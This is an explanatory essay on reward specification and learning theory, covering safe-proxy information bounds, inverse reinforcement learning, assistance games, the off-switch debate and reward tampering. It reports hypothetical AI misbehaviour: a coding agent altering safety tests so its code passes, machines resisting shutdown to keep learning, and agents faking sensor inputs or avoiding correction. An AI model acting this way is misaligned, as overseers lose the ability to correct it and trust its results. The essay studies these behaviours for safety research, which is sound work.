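Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The outage count falls, but the risk of a massive blackout rises. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted. The designers could rule out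 this trick once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Their first theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences:

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *b*).

- *I* is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length, such as a set of comparisons, needs at least this many bits.
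- *V* is the safety threshold.
- *b* is the baseline term, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.
- *D*(*V* ‖ *b*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*b*) + (1 − *V*) log₂[(1 − *V*)/(1 − *b*)]. This is roughly proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. It grows as *b* approaches zero, because safe outcomes are then harder to find by luck.
- *p* is the attainability. For any one outcome, this is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the highest such probability.

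The two factors multiply because the designer has to choose the reward before knowing which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified case in which outcomes fall into 1/*p* groups and the environment makes only one group attainable. If *p* is one in a million, there are a million groups. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward, so in nearly every group that outcome must be a safe one. The designer therefore has to supply information about all million groups, even though only one will be attainable.

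With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.001, the second factor is

0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits.

If attainability is one in a million, the minimum is 3.98 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte. That is a lot to collect through comparisons, since each supplies at most one bit and Aouad and colleagues' largest data set had only 300,000 comparisons. But the information can come from any source, including the text used to train a reward model before any comparisons. Half a megabyte is not prohibitive, then, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would be enough.

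Other values give very different results.

| Baseline term | Attainability | Bits per safe outcome | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 3.98 | 0.5 megabytes |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1 in a million | 48.8 | 6 megabytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a billion | 3.98 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 2^(−16 trillion) | 1 in a million | 8 trillion | 1 million terabytes |

The claim that safe specification is prohibitive depends on values like those in the last row. For a coding agent, an outcome includes all future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes. They also suppose that the designer would need to list perhaps millions or billions of safe outcomes, because the agent doesn't control what users will ask for and so any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable. The full list would then take millions or billions of terabytes.

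The number of outcomes is plausible if the agent needs a separate instruction for each possible future. The figure of one terabyte per outcome is harder to justify. The baseline term enters through a logarithm, so it would have to be about as small as the chance of 16 trillion coin flips all landing heads. A log file may well contain a terabyte of data, but most of it, such as the exact time of each request, makes no difference to whether the outcome is safe. If only 1,000 of its bits mattered, identifying a safe outcome would take a few hundred bits at most.

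### Why some optimisation can still help

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' law. Instead of choosing the best policy by the proxy, the agent chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀).

*P*₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best policies available to someone with no information, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The formula has the same form as the drift penalty for language models. For any limit on information above zero, some proxy within that limit and some λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value, as long as the policies in *P*₀ sometimes differ in how well they really perform.

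For example, two such policies might be worth 0.6 and 0.4 in the actual environment. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 0.5. If the proxy gives 1 to the better policy and 0 to the worse one, an agent under a pressure of λ = 1 chooses the better one 73% of the time, which raises the average to 0.55.

This agrees with the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves, but the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist but not how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny. The penalty is also infinite for any policy outside *P*₀, so the agent can only choose among policies that someone with no information might have picked. This excludes most of what people want from a very capable agent.

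### Do the assumptions hold?

The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Real preferences aren't independent. Someone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday, and a reward model can learn this pattern from a few examples.

Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the probability of reaching any outcome in a group. They argue that this change makes little difference. In an environment without chance, they assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so either all outcomes in a group are attainable or none are, and the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

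That assumption is reasonable for narrow groups but not for broad ones. A capable agent could achieve some version of "the grid runs safely all year" in almost any environment, even though it could not produce one particular set of logs. If such a group had an attainability of 0.9, the bound in the worked example would fall from 4 million bits to 4.4 bits. Marklund and colleagues could reply that no group this broad has the same reward throughout, since it might include a year in which the agent kept the grid safe by cutting off a hospital. The size of the bound therefore depends on how finely outcomes have to be divided before those in each group are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

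The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues agree that this is a poor way to build an agent and suggest learning preferences during use. The agent could receive feedback from designers as they watch it, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and learn from its surroundings what people want. In the simplified case with a million groups, this would help enormously, because the designer could wait to see which group was attainable and supply information about that one alone. Learning during use works only if the feedback arrives before the agent does something irreversible.

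Some evidence suggests that updating the reward helps. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank as researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Yang and colleagues tried a simpler change, leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. In the science experiment, leaving out 50% raised the stronger grader's average late-training score from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell from its peak.

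The last major assumption is that the agent finds the best policy for the proxy in the actual environment. Training usually falls well short of this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an error in the proxy then depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm. In a simple version of the paper's model, training changes the policy's score for an answer at a rate equal to the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current average reward.

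For example, a model might start with three possible answers:

- a bad one with a probability of 60% and a reward of 0
- a mediocre one with a probability of 39% and a reward of 0.5
- an excellent one with a probability of 1% and a reward of 1

The average reward is 0.205, so training initially pushes the mediocre answer up about 14 times as fast as the excellent one, and the model can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training pushes up only the excellent answer. This error helps, even though any measure of accuracy would count it against the proxy. Shang and colleagues also show that an error about an answer the model almost never gives has little effect over a limited period of training.

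These results explain why a flawed reward can work well with present methods, but it could still fail under a much better optimiser, which would find the rare answers too. In a 2022 study that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and others optimised deliberately flawed rewards and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, sometimes with a sudden collapse in the true reward. Good results with one optimiser are therefore weak evidence that the same reward will work with a more capable one.

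Developers also often stop training early and deploy a system that no longer changes. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise any reward while people use it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Marklund and colleagues note that it might still act as if it were pursuing an objective, and they leave open when such a system would be safe.

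## Can a machine learn the right reward from people?

People reveal what they want through what they do, what they say and how they react to a machine. If a machine could work out the right reward from this evidence, nobody would have to write one. Designers would still have to tell the machine how behaviour relates to what people want, and a mistake there can spoil everything it learns.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

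Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, looks for the reward that someone's behaviour maximises, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes one success, in which an algorithm used a skilled pilot's helicopter flights to fill in a few unknown numbers and then flew the helicopter itself.

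Any such algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. The simplest model is that they always take the best action. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes:

*P*(*a*) = e^(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ e^(β*Q*(*a′*)).

Here *Q*(*a*) is the return from taking action *a* and acting well afterwards, the sum covers all available actions, and β measures how reliably the person picks good ones. With β = 1, someone who walks to work 73% of the time and cycles 27% of the time values walking about 1 point more, so how often people make mistakes helps show how strong their preferences are. If the person always walks and the algorithm assumes perfect choices, it can learn that walking is better, but not whether it is better by 0.1 points or by 1,000.

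*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential-based shaping or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects how the rewards rank policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the machine uses the reward in the environment where it learned it.

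A reward that fits people's behaviour in one environment can do a lot of harm in a new one. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is on time half the time. The commuter's reward might be 1 whether the bus is on time or late, but a reward of 1,001 for an on-time bus and −999 for a late one also averages 1 and fits the behaviour equally well. If a new timetable makes the bus on time 49% of the time, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −19. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the environment's probabilities, however small, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are as different as two rewards can be. Changing the discount factor has the same effect, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

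These are worst cases. Few people would lose 999 points over a late bus, and watching the commuter under several timetables would narrow the options. But both remedies require a roughly correct behavioural model.

### A policy that fits opposite rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without assuming that people are roughly rational. They describe a person as a reward, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π, and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, so any pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits.

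For example, someone who wants to lose weight eats a biscuit every night. At least four pairs fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to do well but gives in to temptation | Values health more than biscuits | Keep biscuits out of sight |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep the biscuits coming |
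| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Stop the person from doing anything they now do |
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

All four pairs predict the same actions in every situation, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. Even then, the observer can't rule out any reward, because each one fits the policy when paired with some planner. Whatever the machine does, under some reward its regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, is at least half the worst possible regret.

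When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long. A program that describes a pair needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. The programs for the last three pairs in the table are hardly longer than that, because each pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions.

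The first pair, the sensible one, also has to specify how strong each temptation is and which habits count as mistakes. If this takes another 50,000 bits, and each extra bit halves a pair's probability, the sensible pair is about 2^50,000 times less likely than the absurd ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer. They point to the detail of human biases and to disagreement about what is rational, both between cultures and within one person over time. They do prove that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner *p* and reward *R*, reversing both gives exactly the same behaviour, and describing the reversal takes only a few more bits. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer is a single character.

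People do infer each other's wishes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that don't come from observation alone. One might be that a person's regret the next morning is evidence that eating the biscuit was a mistake. A language model can learn many such assumptions from human writing, but only if its designers decide to trust what people write about themselves. The theorem doesn't rule out learning from people, but someone has to supply the first assumptions.

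### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer's attempt at a reward function is also behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind. Let *w̃* be the weights a designer wrote and *w* the weights of a possible true reward. Then

*P*(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × e^(β*w*·φ̃) / *Z*(*w*).

- φ̃ counts what the robot encounters in the training environment when it follows *w̃*, such as squares of grass and dirt.
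- *w*·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if *w* were the true reward.
- β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.
- *Z*(*w*) adds up e^(β*w*·φ̃) for every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate gets no credit for making all behaviour look good.
- *P*(*w*) is the probability of *w* before the robot sees the written reward.

For example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass and forgets about lava. The training map has no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero and the weight on lava doesn't affect the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

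The robot then has to choose what to do while it is unsure of the reward. Suppose that going straight over lava is worth 1 plus the unknown weight on lava, going around is worth 0.8, and the weight is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5. Going straight has the higher average, 1, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot maximise the worst case instead. The worst case for going straight is −4, so the robot goes around.

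They tested this in a simulated world whose test maps were 5% lava. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers. Both robots did worse, however, if a program first sorted the terrain into the three familiar types.

This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer about such cases. The method assumes that the designer's mistakes are random and that the written reward works in training. Booth and colleagues' experiment with Hungry Thirsty casts doubt on both assumptions, since most participants made the same mistake and many of their rewards failed in the world they were designed for.

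### Learning as a game

A machine that learns a person's reward shouldn't simply adopt it as its own. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should make them coffee, not want some itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. Since both do better when the robot knows what the human wants, the robot has a reason to learn this and the human has a reason to teach it.

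In the example, the human and the robot each act once. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot expecting such a human would infer only that θ is below 0.5, guess 0.25 and make 90 more staples. Together, the 92 staples would be worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, a robot that interprets this as a signal makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The human's choice loses 0.02 in the first round but raises the total by about 4. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

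Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random rewards. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. This is a problem for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the demonstrator is not trying to teach.

In a related game, the robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove that a robot trying to maximise the human's utility never does worse by leaving the decision to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be good or bad for the human.

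Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a rational human to decide, the human will allow the plan only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6. If the human decides wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still better than acting. With these payoffs, the robot should wait whenever the human is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan would therefore act without waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

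That is sometimes the right result, as when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool and the toddler reaches for the off switch. But it means the robot defers only while it is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot information about their preferences. When the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

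### When the machine has learned enough

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI object that a machine can remove its own uncertainty. Suppose a machine has three hypotheses about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers run for the off switch, so the machine rules out blue. If a correct guess is worth 1, choosing now between the other two is worth 0.5. Letting the programmers switch it off might be worth 0.6, because they would pursue what they really want. But resisting, finding out which of the two they prefer and then acting has an expected value of 1. The machine therefore resists, although people want none of the three.

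*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* quotes an exchange about this between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell answered that the example works only because the machine assigned zero probability to every other possibility, which a sensible design would never do. He added that if the machine's final estimate were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what was possible, probably far more than they could achieve on their own. The machine would also have a reason to ask questions if it wasn't sure people would let it keep observing.

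Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also foresee this and resist being switched off now so that it can act later. He expects that any learning rule people can currently state will end up far from human values.

The main disagreement is over whether the machine could be wrong about what people want in a way that no evidence would correct. If the true utility function is among the candidates and the machine interprets behaviour correctly, it stops deferring only once it is right. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that evidence alone can't guarantee this. A machine that assumed people always choose what they like least would see people rushing to switch it off and conclude that they wanted it to continue. Nobody would build that machine on purpose, so the practical question is how much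 damage a more ordinary mistake would do.

### Skalse's agenda

Joar Skalse, who was then finishing a doctorate at Oxford, made this question central to *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda asks seven questions:

1. What is the right way to express goals to an AI system?
2. How similar must two goals be for optimising one to be safe for the other?
3. How should researchers measure the difference between two goals?
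4. What happens when a system optimises a goal that is not similar enough?
5. Which learning methods are sure to arrive at a good goal, and how much data do they need?
6. How sensitive are these methods to wrong assumptions about people?
7. If designers know roughly how wrong a learned goal is, how should a system optimise it?

Skalse thinks rewards will remain important because other methods depend on what people already know how to do. A program that imitates strong chess players may become slightly better than any of them, but it would need something like reward to invent entirely new strategies.

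The agenda focuses on inverse reinforcement learning because people produce far more behaviour than labelled comparisons for training reward models, so a reliable way to learn from behaviour would have enormous amounts of data to draw on. Skalse also said that researchers should probably give up on the method if small errors in the behavioural model can cause large errors in the reward.

The results are discouraging by that test. Skalse and Abate proved that a method which assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption. A method based on the Boltzmann model can still recover the full ranking of policies if its β is wrong, because that only multiplies the learned reward by a constant, but it tolerates no other error. It tolerates more if designers need only the best policy. For example, it can then learn from anyone who takes each action at least occasionally and the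 best actions most often.

Even a slightly wrong discount factor can cause large errors. Suppose someone with γ = 0.98 takes 1 point now over 5 points in 100 steps' time, which they value at only 0.66 points now. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 would conclude that the later reward is less than 2.73 points. Over 500 steps, the same mistake would distort the estimate by a factor of about 160. Psychologists have found that no single γ describes people's discounting well, so in practice any assumed γ is always somewhat wrong.

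### Measuring the distance between rewards

Calling a learned reward "slightly wrong" requires a way to measure the error. Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work, because the difference can be large even when the preferences are the same, as when every reward is multiplied by 10. Changing a reward from 0.01 to −0.01 makes only a tiny difference but can reverse a preference. Skalse and Abate describe a family of measures, called STARC metrics, that first remove differences that don't affect preferences. They cancel shaping and the movement of reward between an action's possible results, then divide each reward function by its overall size before measuring the distance between the two.

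In a single choice between three options, this means subtracting the average reward from each reward, then scaling the rewards so their squares add up to 1. If the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1, half the straight-line distance gives these results.

| Learned rewards | After standardising | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.5 |
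| 1, 2, 3 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 |

The distance, *d*, limits how much harm the learned reward can do. If the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

*J*(π₁) − *J*(π₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J* − min *J*) × *d*,

where *J* is the true return and *U* is a constant for the environment. The distance also gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss, so a large distance always means that some change the learned reward favours would be costly. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

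This strengthens Russell's reply to Yudkowsky, because a reward that is 0.1% off by a measure like this causes only a small loss, provided *U* is not too large. But the guarantee applies to one environment and one discount factor, and calculating the distance requires the true reward. Skalse and collaborators have also derived a rule for how far a system can optimise a learned reward without lowering the true return. The rule requires an upper limit on the distance, and designers can't calculate that limit if they don't know how wrong their model of people is.

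Designers can measure how well a reward model predicts data it has seen, but *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* lists a paper whose title includes the claim that low training error does not guarantee low regret. For example, suppose an action worth 0 appears once in 10,000 examples, and the model wrongly scores it 2 but correctly scores every other action 1. The model's average error is only 0.0002, yet a system that maximises the score takes the bad action every time and earns 0 instead of 1.

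A low enough average error would rule this out. If every action makes up at least one example in 10,000, an average error of 0.00001 means no score is off by more than 0.1. But the rarer an action is, the lower the average error has to be, and actions missing from the data could have any score.

### A forecast and an objection

Skalse's agenda addresses outer alignment, the problem of specifying what people want an AI system to do. It leaves aside inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue that goal and not something that only coincided with it in training, such as the dark specks that the robot chases. In February 2025, Skalse wrote that it was "entirely realistic" to develop a mathematical theory of outer alignment in perhaps one to three years, with a bit more attention from researchers.

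Almost two years later, parts of the seven questions have answers. For example, Shakerinava and colleagues have results on goals that need two numbers, Marklund and colleagues on how much information a safe reward needs, and Aouad and colleagues on the value of more comparisons. None of these results shows that a practical method will learn a good reward from people when its assumptions about them are wrong.

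The forecast did not account for AI systems that prove theorems. These systems now solve problems that had been open for decades, so finding proofs is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is harder to find assumptions about people that are both accurate and strong enough to prove anything useful.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that this line of work assumes a labelled variable for human preferences, which real systems lack. In the paperclip game, that variable is θ, and the designers can tell the robot to maximise the reward it defines. A modern AI system learns its own model of the world, in which nothing is labelled "human values", so designers would have to find the right part of the model before they could tell the system to act on it.

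Yudkowsky made a similar point to Russell: engineers can reward a machine when a webcam shows paperclips, but they don't know how to direct it towards the paperclips themselves. Russell thought future systems might combine deep learning with methods that designers can program more directly.

Current language models can describe people's wishes in detail, so they must contain much of the relevant information in some form. Designers can use this information by rewarding a system according to a model's judgements, but those judgements are another proxy that the system can learn to exploit.

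## What stops a machine from interfering with its own reward?

A machine could have the right reward function and still go wrong if it can reach the sensor, program or person that produces the reward. The classic example is an experiment from the 1950s, in which the psychologist James Olds put an electrode in a rat's brain and used a hand-held button to send quarter-second pulses of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last pulse. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner then let rats press a bar to send the current themselves. Yampolskiy recounts in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) that rats in such experiments pressed without rest, lost interest in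 food and crossed an electrified grid to reach the control.

AI researchers call the same behaviour wireheading when a machine does it. Reward tampering is a broader term for any interference with the process that produces the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) separates wireheading from other reward hacking because the remedies differ. A boat that circles for bonus targets needs a better reward function, while a machine that can change its own score needs a design that keeps the score out of its control.

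### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Their agent has a delusion box, a device between the world and its sensors. As part of each action, the agent can program the box to replace what it would have observed with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau assumed an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and picks the action with the highest expected utility. They compared four versions:

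- The reinforcement learning agent maximises its reward signal. It uses the box to set the signal to 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but it judges success by its observations. It uses the box to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent gains utility by predicting its next observation. It feeds itself a series that is easy to predict.
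- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. The box can only show it what it has programmed, so it does not keep using the box.

Let *p* be the first agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *p* per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most *p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*), so the agent does better by using the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). An agent that expects 0.5 without the box will therefore switch to using it by the time it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. The agent can explore until it is nearly certain, so a higher reward without the box only delays the switch, unless that reward is already the maximum.

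A machine that can give itself full reward may still have reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau went on to let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reinforcement learning agent is then the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. The reinforcement learning agent can still see the rest of the world while faking its reward, so it can watch for threats. Ring and Orseau mention that a goal-seeking agent might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate to make itself safe enough to use the box.

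### Utility computed from a model of the world

All three agents that use the box judge success by what they observe. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then compute its utility from the state of the world in that model. If the agent fakes an observation, its model includes the faking, so the faked observation adds no utility.

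In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on–off variables that follow a nearly fixed pattern. The agent sees two of them and gains utility by guessing the third correctly. It can overwrite what it sees, but then it has to work out the third variable from memory. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so the agent's guesses would go from certain to 99% accurate and get worse the longer it went without real observations, and it therefore leaves its sensors alone.

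Hibbard showed this for only two examples, and the result depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by observing, so it loses this reason to protect its sensors. Designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. A utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy works only if something in the learned model corresponds to John Smith and his health. The model must be accurate too, but Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argued that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems than wireheading. It might, for example, mistake a pistol for a hair dryer.

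Yampolskiy reviewed this and other proposals and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain capacity. Many researchers agreed with Yudkowsky that an advanced agent would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, and so refuse to corrupt them. Yampolskiy objected that the agent would also have to predict what the change would do. If it judged 99% of changes correctly, its chance of judging 1,000 changes without a mistake would be about 0.004%.

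This calculation treats every decision as equally risky and every mistake as fatal. An agent can decline a change if it doesn't know what the change would do, as a sensible person declines an unknown pill. But the objection is stronger for a machine that must keep rewriting itself to improve, since it can't decline every change.

### Three places to interfere

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which designs remove the incentive to tamper, and under what assumptions. A machine can interfere in three places:

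- It can change the reward function itself. One night Lenat's program Eurisko changed its own rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then met its new goal by doing nothing until morning.
- It can influence the feedback that trains the reward function, for example by avoiding a person who would correct it.
- It can leave the reward function intact but give it false inputs. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived.

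Everitt and colleagues analyse these cases with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what. Squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent other facts about the world, and diamonds represent rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. Two rules do most of the work:

1. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.
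2. If every path from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

In a causal diagram of a cleaning robot, one path runs from the robot's action to the floor and then to the reward. If the robot can reach the program that computes its reward, another path runs from the action through that program to the reward. Designers want to keep the path through the floor and remove the path through the program. The diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

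### Judging the future by the present reward

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the path through the program. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. A standard agent maximises the sum of *R*(*S_t*; Θ*_t*), where *S_t* is the state at a future step *t* and Θ*_t* is the reward function in force at that step. The new design maximises the sum of *R*(*S_t*; Θ*_k*), where *k* is the present step. The agent plans as follows:

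1. It reads the reward function now in force.
2. It predicts the states that each possible plan would lead to.
3. It scores all those states with the present reward function, even if the plan would change that function along the way.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever reward function is in force at the next step.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. At every step, the agent earns 1 for a diamond in the area and loses 1 for each rock there. It can also step on a tile that makes rocks worth 1 instead of −1. A standard agent steps on the tile and pushes everything in, because it then earns 3 per step. Under the current reward function, before the tile changes it, the same result scores 1 − 2 = −1, while the diamond alone scores 1. An agent that judges outcomes by its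 current reward function therefore has no reason to step on the tile.

This leaves open how the agent should treat corrections. Suppose the reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds by mistake, and the user will correct it if the agent passes by. The result depends on whether the agent takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour.

| Design | What the agent does |
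|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1, then collects both |
| Judges by the present reward and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Judges by the present reward and plans as if that reward would guide all its later actions | Lets the user correct it and gathers the diamond |

The last design does what the user wants, assuming that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that it scores only the state of the world. The first assumption fails if others can read the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Because the agent has no interest in changes to its reward function, it also won't protect the function from accidents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar finding from 2016, that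 an agent which ignores the effects of modifying itself may modify itself out of indifference.

Several problems remain even if the assumptions hold. The agent pursues a wrong reward until someone corrects it. It doesn't plan for corrections, so it may spend hours pushing rocks into the goal area and then have to push them out again.

The agent can still tamper with its inputs. If the reward function scores what a camera shows, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over the lens and get the maximum reward from its present reward function. Designers can give the agent a copy of the program that computes its reward, but they can't easily give it a formula for how the world produces camera images. Everitt and colleagues therefore use Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent records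 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), but after more training it records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour.

The design also requires an agent that predicts the future and consults its reward function before acting. Many learning algorithms don't do this, and they can learn to tamper without planning to, because training reinforces whatever produces reward, including tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested small agents with a bounded reward modelled on bodily needs. They solved a task with a key and a door in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they could also tamper with the reward. On a second task, success fell from 20 of 20 runs to none, although the researchers had expected 6. An upper limit on the reward was therefore not enough to keep these agents solving the tasks.

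### Learning a reward without steering it

A machine that learns its reward from people while it acts may be able to steer what it learns, like the drone that asks a leading question. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Banking is easier to do well in than medicine, so the child would earn a reward of 10 as a banker if banking is the goal, but only 1 as a doctor if medicine is the goal.

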